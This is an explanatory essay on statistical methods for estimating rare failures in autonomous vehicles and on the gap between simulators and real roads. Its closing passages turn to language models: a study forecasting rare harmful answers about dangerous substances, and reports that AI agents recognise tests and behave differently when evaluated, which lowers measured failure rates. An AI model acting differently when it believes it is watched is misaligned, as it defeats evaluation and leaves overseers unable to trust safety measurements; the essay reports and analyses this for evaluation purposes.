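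Repeating the simulation may not reveal a missing type of failure. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that when failures lie in several separate regions, the samples can become trapped in one of them. For example, a car might drift gradually towards the left-hand barrier but leave the road on the right only after a late swerve. The early levels would contain mostly left-hand drifts, and few or no runs that could end on the right would survive. Kanjilal and Bect choose the levels so that samples survive in several directions.

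Splitting doesn't help with failures that have no warning stage. Suppose a car crashes through gradual loss of distance with probability 10⁻⁶, and through a sudden software freeze with probability 10⁻⁵. The freeze is equally likely in safe and dangerous runs, so selecting dangerous runs doesn't make it more common. The 6,000 runs have only about a 6% chance of containing a freeze, so the estimate will usually be about 10⁻⁶, which is about one eleventh of the true crash probability.

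### Splitting in two lane-change studies

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) tested splitting on a car that must change lanes to avoid an obstacle while two slower vehicles also change lanes ahead. Each run lasted four seconds. The randomness came from a perception error model fitted to a lidar detector's mistakes on nuScenes.

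The study used four rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which other researchers had already written in a formal language. A rule in this form gives each run a score, which is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it. For the rule on safe distance, the score is the smallest margin during the run. Engineers can therefore measure danger for any rule they can write in this form. The study started with 250 runs and replaced the 25 safest at each stage. The table shows estimates averaged over five repetitions, with 100,000 plain runs as the reference.

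| Violation | Reference | Splitting | Adaptive importance sampling | 250 plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to the vehicle ahead | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| Unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 0 |
| Driving too slowly | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |
| Driving faster than traffic to the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 |

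Splitting gave estimates within about a third of the reference for the first three rules. For the most rarely violated rule, its estimate was seven times the reference, though that reference is based on only about five violations. For this rule, the estimate also depended heavily on the number of runs discarded at each stage. If too few or too many were discarded, all the runs could end up with the same score, leaving none to copy.

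The errors in the importance sampling column suggest that an earlier estimate may also be far too low. Innes and Ramamoorthy used the same adaptive method in their 2022 braking study, where it gave a crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ and no reference value was available. In the lane-change test, where they could check it, its estimates were too low by factors ranging from 1,300 to more than 10¹⁸.

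The comparison with 250 plain runs makes splitting look better than it is, because splitting also had to simulate the replacement runs. If splitting discards a tenth of the runs at each stage, it needs about 53 stages to reach a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻³, which adds some 1,300 partial runs to the first 250. The splitting estimates varied by about 72%, while plain sampling with 1,600 runs would have a relative error of about 42% for the slow-driving rule, so violations this common are easy enough to count directly.

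A second study, *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024), looked at rarer events by simulating two automated cars moving into the same middle lane from opposite sides. Each car was surrounded by six nested ellipses, the largest twice the size of the smallest, and a level counted as reached when the matching ellipses of the two cars touched. One car could detect the other within a certain range and turn back. Increasing that range by about 10% reduced the estimated collision probability from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷.

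Splitting and plain sampling agreed to within 10% at the two shortest ranges. Plain sampling found no collisions at the other three, which is odd for the third range. The plain estimates at the two shortest ranges are 180 and 79 per million, so there were probably a million runs at each setting. Splitting gave 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ at the third range, so a million plain runs there should have produced seven or eight collisions. Either there were fewer plain runs or the splitting estimate is too high.

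### Neural bridge sampling

At a hard level, a run that misses by a centimetre counts for nothing. In 2020 Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels with a gradual preference for dangerous runs. They multiply the ordinary probability of each run by

e^(−β × distance from failure)

and raise β in stages. At β = 0 the runs are ordinary. At β = 1 per metre, a run that misses failure by one metre keeps 37% of its ordinary probability, and one that misses by five metres keeps 0.7%. The method estimates how much total probability remains from one stage to the next, and these ratios multiply in the same way as the fractions in splitting.

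It also uses gradients, which show how a small change in each random input would affect the danger. The engineer can therefore alter a run in a direction that is likely to make it more dangerous, rather than at random as in subset simulation. Normalizing flows reshape the distributions at successive stages so that they overlap more, which makes the ratios between them more accurate.

For each system, Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows their results converted to relative errors.

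| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing car, first driver | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second driver | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

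Ordinary splitting already worked well on the rockets, which faced random gusts of wind described by 100 numbers. It did worse than plain sampling on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. Other researchers had proved that this car's neural network controller met its performance target when the car started from rest. With a tiny random starting speed, the controller occasionally failed, and the failures formed such an irregular region that the copies explored it badly.

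The two racing drivers were neural networks with almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but the one that scored 903 was more than twice as likely to have a disastrous race. Neither plain sampling nor ordinary splitting was accurate enough to show this difference. The racing simulator could not supply gradients, so the researchers estimated them with a statistical approximation of the simulator. Engineers would often have to do the same for a simulator that renders camera images.

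### Training an agent to cause failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to test a prototype of ACAS X. A search algorithm controls the simulator's random numbers and learns by trial and error how to bring two aircraft too close together.

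The algorithm's reward has two parts. At each step, the algorithm receives the log-probability of what just happened. These values add up to the log-probability of the whole run, so unlikely events reduce the total reward more than likely ones. If the run ends without a near mid-air collision, the algorithm also receives a large penalty that increases with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Without that distance, every miss would receive the same penalty, and the search would be little better than random sampling.

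The search found near mid-air collisions in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters and 25% of the three-aircraft encounters. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft advised to climb was now below the other and climbed towards it. In others, three aircraft were all advised to follow the same climb rate and converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about that flaw, which suggests the search finds real problems.

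The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search found a route to failure, however improbable. Lee and colleagues also gave each failure a likelihood, 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ in one case, but used it only to compare failures. This likelihood is a probability density for one exact sequence of movements, so its value would change if they measured altitude in metres instead of feet.

Diffusion-based failure sampling aims to find varied failures. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, such as images, through many small corrections. In this method, the model generates sequences of sensor errors. The engineer simulates each sequence, keeps those that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them and repeats. The rounds resemble the levels of splitting, but the engineer doesn't record what fraction of ordinary runs would reach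 each one, so the rounds don't provide fractions to multiply into a failure probability, as the levels of splitting do.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* shows how little the share of generated failures reveals about risk. Its researchers spent three weeks on plain simulations of a junction, including 707 million runs for the rarest case, and compared the results with runs from their diffusion models:

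| Direction of the other vehicle | True collision probability | Collisions among generated runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.48% | 6 |
| East | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 170 |
| West | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94% | 430 |
| South | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 150,000 |

Vehicles from the south have the highest value in the third column but were the least dangerous, so that column is not a measure of risk. The models also varied in how much of the real variety of failures they reproduced. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model for the north scored 0.90 and the one for the west only 0.43. Calculating these scores required the plain simulations that such a model is supposed to replace.

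### A commercial lorry

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Stanford and the lorry company Torc Robotics, July 2026) applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling to a commercial planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's path. In the test scenario, another vehicle cut into the lorry's lane on a motorway while random errors shifted where the lorry perceived that vehicle to be.

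The researchers assumed the size of these errors. They used a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation that grows with distance:

along the road: 0.02 × distance + 1
across the road: 0.00625 × distance + 0.2

For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the error along the road therefore has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The paper treats the formula as a specified upper limit on sensor error, and argues that a lorry whose sensors stay within that limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

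That argument is incomplete because the formula limits the size of the errors, but the search treats them as independent from one step to the next. Real position errors can persist across steps, so a sensor can meet the specification and still produce dangerous sequences of errors far more often than the model predicts.

The plain simulations took 26 hours and produced no collisions. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40% of its plain runs, so the commercial planner was clearly much better. After 1,000 training runs each, the two searches gave these results:

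| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average log-probability of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The last column matters more than the collision rates. If these are natural logarithms, the gap of about 1,380 means the diffusion model's failures were typically about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as likely as those from adaptive stress testing. Some of the gap may come from differences in how long the runs lasted before the collision. Even so, the assumed noise would probably never produce most of the collisions behind adaptive stress testing's 94.6% rate in practice. Those collisions also followed a few similar patterns, and included errors that needlessly pushed the perceived vehicle to the right before the collision.

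Each error sequence that led to a failure in the diffusion model's runs was about as likely as the sequences in ordinary runs, but so few sequences cause a collision that 2,000 plain runs produced none. Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were physically unavoidable, because the lorry would have had to brake harder than it could. The other five point to faults in the planner, which makes them the most useful result for its developers.

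Both searches chose the errors in order to cause collisions, so neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is a failure probability. The rates also depend on how well the researchers trained the search. In preliminary tests, changing the learning rate reduced the collision rate of adaptive stress testing from 96% to 3% with the same lorry, planner and scenario. To convert such results into a probability, the researchers would need an importance weight for every run, but they did not calculate these weights. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the field more generally for reporting failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

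By the rule of three, 2,000 plain runs without a collision show with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below 0.15% per run, for this one manoeuvre and the assumed noise. The searches prove that the probability is above zero. The results are therefore consistent with one collision in a thousand manoeuvres and also with one in a billion.

### Extrapolating from near misses

An engineer who has seen no failures can also try to extrapolate from near misses. Suppose the gap fell below three metres in 100 of 10,000 plain runs and below two metres in ten of them, a tenfold drop in frequency. If the frequency keeps falling tenfold with each metre, the gap falls below one metre once in 10,000 runs and reaches zero once in 100,000, which gives an estimated crash probability of 10⁻⁵.

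Extreme-value theory partly supports this. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big random sample follow one of three patterns, depending on whether the tail of the distribution falls off exponentially, falls off more slowly, or stops at a fixed limit. The example assumes an exponential tail. An engineer cannot learn from the theory how far out the pattern begins, or whether ten near misses are far enough out.

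The assumption holds only if near misses and crashes have the same causes, and the estimate can be too high or too low when they don't. If emergency braking activates at two metres, the car may be much less likely to cover the last two metres than the pattern suggests, and the estimate will then be too high. But if the car never detected the obstacle in most of the runs that come within one metre, nearly all runs that come that close will end in a crash. The true probability will then be close to 10⁻⁴, and the estimate will be too low.

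Small samples cause error even if the tail is perfectly exponential. The estimate in this example depends on the cube of the ratio of ten near misses to 100. That ratio has a relative error of about 30%, so the crash probability is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction.

### A test on language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of extrapolation on AI models. A developer might try a model on a thousand requests before release, while users will send it billions. The researchers wanted to use the small set to predict the worst response in the large one.

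Language models offer an advantage that cars do not. A model chooses its words at random, so a request that it refuses today still has some probability of producing a harmful answer, and the researchers can often calculate that probability directly. A refusal therefore becomes a near miss with an exact measurement. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

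ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the expected score of the worst request in a much larger set. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst 1% of requests each have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and the worst 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in requests, to 2.67 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would therefore produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst in 1,000.

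Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024, along with the versions of those models before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000.

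The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

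In these tests, the small and large sets of requests came from the same source. Real users may invent kinds of request that the sample does not contain, and the fitted line does not account for those. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, whereas a developer going from a thousand test requests to a billion would be extrapolating a millionfold.

### What engineers at a carmaker think

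In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing automated driving to 21 practitioners at a large car company. Sixteen of the papers were about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one of these was meant to estimate a failure probability. It used subset simulation on car-following situations learned from real traffic. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques. Their main difficulty was that even simple scenarios need many variables, and they could not tell from the papers how the methods would perform with so many.

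They had mixed views on searches that train an agent to cause failures. They liked one that coordinated several surrounding vehicles, because it resembled their own work on traffic that reacts to the car. They doubted the realism of two others, which rewarded the agent only for making the car break requirements, and found the scenarios from one of them hard to interpret. The lorry study's collisions under practically impossible noise show that their doubts about realism are justified.

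Some of the obstacles had little to do with statistics. Splitting needs a simulator that can restart a run from any point and continue it differently, but many of the company's scenarios were recordings that its engineers could not yet freely modify. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods. These are the views of one company's staff after short presentations, so other manufacturers may be further ahead or behind.

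## Why simulators are least reliable in dangerous situations

Plain counting, importance sampling and splitting all estimate how often the simulated car crashes. Call that probability p_sim and the real one p_real. The error in an estimate then has two parts:

estimate − p_real = (estimate − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real)

Sampling error, the difference between the estimate and p_sim, shrinks as the engineer adds runs, and a faster estimator shrinks it sooner. Neither reduces simulator error, which is the difference between p_sim and p_real.

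Simulators are most likely to be wrong in dangerous situations, because engineers build and tune them mainly with data from ordinary driving, which contains few skids, near misses or crashes. The error can go in either direction. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls it "false confidence" when a simulator misses failures that would happen on the road, and "false alarms" when it produces failures that would not.

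### A bound that rarely helps

There is a standard mathematical limit on simulator error. Let P be the distribution of real runs and Q the distribution of simulated ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| over all runs x

A collision is one such event, so p_real and p_sim can differ by at most TV(P, Q). If an engineer could show that TV(P, Q) was below 10⁻⁸, a simulated collision probability of 10⁻⁷ would be within 10⁻⁸ of the real one.

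This is difficult to show. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that loads never fall off lorries, and that in reality a falling load causes a crash in one run in 100,000. If the simulated crash probability is 10⁻⁷, the real one is about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher. The total variation distance between simulated and real runs is only 10⁻⁵, so by this measure the simulator looks almost flawless. An engineer who compares it with 1,000 real runs has only about a 1% chance of seeing a falling load, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01. For a 95% chance, the engineer needs about 300,000 real runs, enough to discover the risk without a simulator.

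Harmless differences cause the opposite problem. Suppose a run uses 300 independent, normally distributed random numbers, and the simulator's average for each is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. Any one of these errors would matter little by itself, but together they produce a total variation distance of 0.61. The bound then allows the real crash probability to be anything from zero to about 61%.

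Engineers therefore have to examine the parts of a simulator separately and repeat some of its tests in the real world.

### Synthetic camera images

Some simulators draw camera images from hand-built 3D models. Newer ones reconstruct a street from a recorded drive, often with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images.

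*DecoupleGS* (2026) measured how much such images change a driving system's behaviour. Its researchers gave UniAD, a neural network that plans a path from camera images, the real images from recorded drives and then four simulators' versions of them:

| Images | Average error of the planned path | Minimum time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
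| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

All four simulators made the driving look more dangerous than it did with real images. If the safety-critical event were a time-to-collision below three seconds, the system would pass with real images but fail in three of the four simulators.

An engineer can't simply correct for this, because the error is not always in the same direction. In *NeuroNCAP* (2024), UniAD and a similar network, VAD, had collision rates on reconstructed images that were similar to or lower than those on the originals. UniAD detected objects equally well in both, while VAD's detection score fell by about three points, so images can be realistic enough for one network but not another. The comparison used 14 nuScenes recordings, less than five minutes of driving.

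These measurements also followed the recorded path, where reconstructions work best. *FlowSim* (2026) points out that a reconstruction fits one recorded trajectory, and once the simulated car leaves it, the simulator has to extrapolate views that no camera captured. A car that swerves around a stopped lorry may need images of a side of the lorry that was never recorded. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) fills such gaps with a generative model that produces a complete vehicle from a single view. The model was adapted using images of about 20,000 real vehicles, so the missing side will look plausible, but it can't be checked against the recording. Since emergencies make cars leave their normal paths, a dangerous run is likely to contain more invented imagery than a safe one.

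Reconstructions may still be good enough for choosing between versions of the software. *Instant NuRec* (2026) tested five versions of a driving policy with a fast reconstruction method and a slower one, and the five ranked in the same order under both. However, the two methods could share the same faults, and a simulator that made every version crash ten times too often would still rank them correctly. A stricter check is to drive the same street in reality and in the reconstruction. *Cam2Sim* (2026) sets up this comparison for a road with three bends and parked cars.

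### Tyres and brakes at the limit

Simple vehicle models work well in gentle driving but less well in emergency braking. *OSC2Runner* (2026) compared stopping distances in CARLA with the textbook formula v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. For a gentle stop from 80 km/h at 2.5 metres per second squared, the formula gives 98.7 metres and the simulated car took 95.2, which is 4% less. In an emergency stop from the same speed, the car's deceleration peaked at 12 metres per second squared. The formula gives 20.6 metres for that peak value, but the car took 28.3, which is 37% more.

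The distances differ partly because the formula assumes peak braking from the first instant. The comparison can't show which distance is right because no real car was tested, and a peak of 12 m/s² requires more grip than ordinary road tyres usually have. In a test with a stopped vehicle 25 metres ahead, the choice of model would determine whether the car hits it.

*R-CARLA* (2025) compared simulated laps with those of a real automated go-kart. Simulated lap times were off by 5.48 seconds with CARLA's standard physics. An improved vehicle model reduced the error to 1.03 seconds.

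Even a detailed simulator can be wrong outside normal operating conditions. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports that a simulated racing car's brake temperature was far too high during the first two braking events and accurate once the brakes reached their working temperature. The grip of these brakes depends on temperature, so the simulator could misjudge the first hard stop. In ordinary driving, an emergency stop is often the first hard stop of a journey, although ordinary car brakes are less sensitive to heat.

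A simulator can also be less accurate for manoeuvres that weren't used to calibrate it. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) gave a small physical car and its simulated copy identical commands. The copy's turning radius was 14% too small on right turns and 45% too small on left turns, probably because it was calibrated on right turns.

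### Other people in the last few seconds

Suppose two cars are 30 metres apart, both travelling at 30 metres per second, and the one in front brakes hard. If both brake equally hard, they collide only if the rear driver takes more than a second to react. A simulator in which every driver reacts within 0.8 seconds may reproduce ordinary traffic very well, because drivers rarely need to react that fast there, but it will produce no collisions in this emergency. If one real driver in 20 takes longer than a second, the true collision probability is 5%.

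Measurements of real people in dangerous situations are scarce. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and only one reported comparing how people drove in a real vehicle and in virtual reality.

In Stroeve's hardest encounters, changing only the pilots' responses made near mid-air collisions five times as common among aircraft using TCAS II. Any car simulator in which all drivers are polite and attentive could be wrong by a similar factor.

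### How often each situation occurs

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated an automated car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated in the road and walked on. They drew the pedestrian's starting delay (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping and the length of the pause uniformly from fixed ranges. They counted a test as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests.

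Uniform ranges suited their aim of finding dangerous tests to repeat on a track, but the 2% is not the probability of danger at a real junction. Most of the unsafe tests lay in one cluster of timings and distances, so that probability depends on how often real pedestrians behave that way.

The easiest simulator error to repair is generating situations at the wrong frequencies. An engineer who later learns how pedestrians really behave can reweight the saved runs, as in importance sampling, without rerunning the simulation. But reweighting can't add a situation that the simulator never generated, such as a child who turns back. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists how simulator realism affects a safety claim as one of several unresolved questions.

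### Runs that change when repeated

A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated tests in CARLA with the same starting conditions and events, and found that the vehicles' paths varied significantly. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests had inconsistent outcomes, depending on the definition of failure.

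*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces such differences to the physics engine, rounding, the order in which the computer schedules events, the time a neural network takes to respond, and delays in messages between programs. Real cars have some of these delays too, so the variation can be realistic, but in a simulation it depends on the engineer's computers.

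*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Apollo in the SVL simulator and found many failures that were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo itself was not deterministic. The simulations also became slower and less responsive as the number of tests grew. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes a very large number of tests. If late images from an overloaded computer cause even one crash in 10,000 runs, the simulator can't measure a crash probability of one in a million.

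The 2022 study discarded its inconsistent tests, which was reasonable for building a machine-learning dataset but would bias a probability estimate. A test that fails on one repetition in ten contributes a tenth of a failure to the estimate, and many such tests lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### Searches that find the simulator's faults

Searching for crashes in a faulty simulator will often turn up crashes caused by its faults. Suppose a car really crashes in one run in ten million, but a rendering bug hides the vehicle ahead and causes a crash in one simulated run in a million. Perfect importance sampling will then give a crash probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the true value. A search that settles on the easiest way to crash may return only crashes caused by the bug.

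An experiment with a small car suggests that optimised disturbances exploit simulated images in this way. For *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues (2021) built a simulated copy of a one-sixteenth-scale car and its 11-metre track. They trained three steering network designs, each once on simulated images and once on real ones. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

The researchers then disturbed the camera images while the cars drove. Some disturbances were general corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. Others were adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm calculates a pattern of pixel changes that pushes a particular network to steer left or right. The table compares how badly the cars failed:

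| Disturbance | Tests | Worse in simulation | Equally severe | Worse in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General corruptions | 285 | 15% | 58% | 27% |
| Adversarial attacks | 36 | 44% | 56% | 0% |

One design failed in eight of 12 simulated attacks and in none of the 12 physical ones. The researchers attribute this to simulated images being clean and predictable, which lets an algorithm exploit exact pixel values that real lighting and noise would alter. The simulator therefore exaggerated the disturbances that an algorithm had optimised but tended to understate general ones.

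A search can also find failures that occur only because the simulated traffic is unrealistic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes tests in which another vehicle cuts in so suddenly that no car could avoid it, and calls the resulting verdict a false rejection. Engineers can catch many of these cases by calculating whether the car could have stopped or swerved in time, as the Torc study did for its lorry. Rendering bugs are harder to catch, because the crashes they cause may look just like real perception failures.

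### Repeating simulated tests on real vehicles

Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of their simulated pedestrian tests on a closed track in California. Two had been unsafe in simulation and five had been safe. A Lincoln saloon running Apollo turned at the real junction while a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

The unsafe tests produced unsafe driving in five of eight track runs, including one collision with the dummy. The safe tests produced safe driving in 14 of 15. In the exception, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In one run of a test the researchers had chosen as comfortably safe, the car came within 2.79 metres, only just above their limit.

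Some of this variation came from the track, where the researchers started the dummy by hand after a countdown. To separate the causes, they simulated several track runs five times each, using the actual timing from each run. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by much more than they differed from each other. For example, the simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator misjudged the effect of a slight uphill slope.

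In Stocco and colleagues' tests with small cars, the physical and simulated results matched less often when the simulated test succeeded. Of 86 tests that succeeded in simulation, 61 also succeeded physically. In four of the others the car briefly left the road, and in 21 it left and could not return. Judging by the totals, about nine in ten of the tests that failed in simulation also failed physically.

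In a 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco separated easy obstacle-avoidance tests from hard ones. The car used either a neural network that steered from camera images or a lidar-based system with separate perception and planning. The obstacles stood on straight stretches after bends in the easy test, and on a bend and just after it in the hard test.

| Driving system and test | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
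|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation and reality agreed perfectly on the easy tests, so an engineer who validated the simulator on only those tests would have trusted it. On the hard obstacles, its predictions were wrong for both systems, in opposite directions. It also missed every failure of the camera network in a room absent from the network's training data.

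Together, the three experiments give these agreement rates:

| Experiment | Safe in simulation, also safe in reality | Unsafe in simulation, also unsafe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 14 of 15 (93%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Stocco and colleagues, small car with corrupted images | 61 of 86 (71%) | about 91% |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), small car with obstacles | 17 of 24 (71%) | 0 of 5 |

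The samples are small and the researchers chose many of the tests because they were difficult, so these percentages do not describe simulators in general. But even excellent agreement would say little about a rare event. Let a be the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality, and b the share of simulated successes that fail in reality. Then:

p_real = a × p_sim + b × (1 − p_sim)

With a = 5/8, b = 1/15 and p_sim = 2%, as in the pedestrian experiment, p_real is about 7.8%, roughly four times p_sim. The track tests deliberately included borderline cases, so the real value of b for that junction is probably lower. When p_sim is tiny, b matters far more than a. If p_sim is 10⁻⁶, b must be no more than about 10⁻⁶ for p_real to be at most twice p_sim. By the rule of three, showing that b is this low takes about three million real runs without a failure.

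Nobody can do that on a track. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people and half a day to set up their test, then another half-day to complete about 25 runs. At 25 runs every half-day, even the 300,000 runs needed to notice the falling loads would take about 16 years of daily testing.

Engineers can at least choose carefully which simulated tests to repeat physically. Stocco and colleagues repeated only those simulated successes in which the steering network's uncertainty was above the median. This cut the number of physical tests by about half but would have missed four of the 25 real failures. It is harder to infer from a successful test that the system would also succeed in similar situations. That inference requires the system to be consistent, for example by always passing an easier test after passing a harder one, and most of the eight open driving systems in *Testing Autonomous Driving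 Systems* lacked such consistency.

Running the same test in a second simulator is a cheaper check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows a lane-keeping system that failed in two simulators and succeeded in a third on the same road. Such a disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is weaker evidence because two simulators can leave out the same hazard. An engineer who discards every failure that only one simulator produces may discard a real one that the other can't reproduce.

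### Realism only where it changes the errors

Innes and Ramamoorthy argue, however, that a simulator only has to reproduce the system's errors, not every detail of the scene.

The 2025 small-car experiment tested this directly. The lidar-based system failed in half of its real runs with hard obstacles and in none of the simulated ones. The researchers then bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. Both the real car and the simulated one completed all eight runs, and the average difference between their paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The simulator lacked realistic perception errors. Its physics was also inaccurate, since the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one on the same throttle commands, but that didn't affect the outcome here.

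This supports the reply for a slow car on a small indoor track. The reply may not hold at motorway speed, where an error in braking distance can decide whether the car stops in time. Perception is also not always the cause of failures. Of the six unsafe runs in their track tests, Fremont and colleagues attributed only one to perception, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's movement, and four to the planner, typically because it alternated between giving way and going ahead. An accurate model of missed detections would not by itself have reproduced those four runs. Also, eight runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

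The argument is also hard to apply in practice, because the researchers learned which unrealistic features mattered by driving the real car, and engineers have few or no real cases of rare failures to learn from. *FlowSim* goes further and skips the images, simulating the internal numbers that the driving network would have computed from them. This removes the need for lifelike images, but engineers still need real data from dangerous situations to check the numbers.

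Most research does not measure safety outcomes. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, such as image similarity or detection accuracy. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported whether the system passed its tests or how often it disengaged.

### Systems that recognise a test

Testing language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or managing files, introduces another kind of simulator error, because an agent may notice that a situation is artificial and behave differently. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the AI company Anthropic has found its models doing this in some scenarios and believes they may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

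Anthropic has tried to measure the effect with tools that read a model's internal state. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored above the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. A score above the threshold means that the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The essay's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

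A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose an agent does something dangerous with probability f whenever it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured failure rate is:

measured rate = (1 − r) × f

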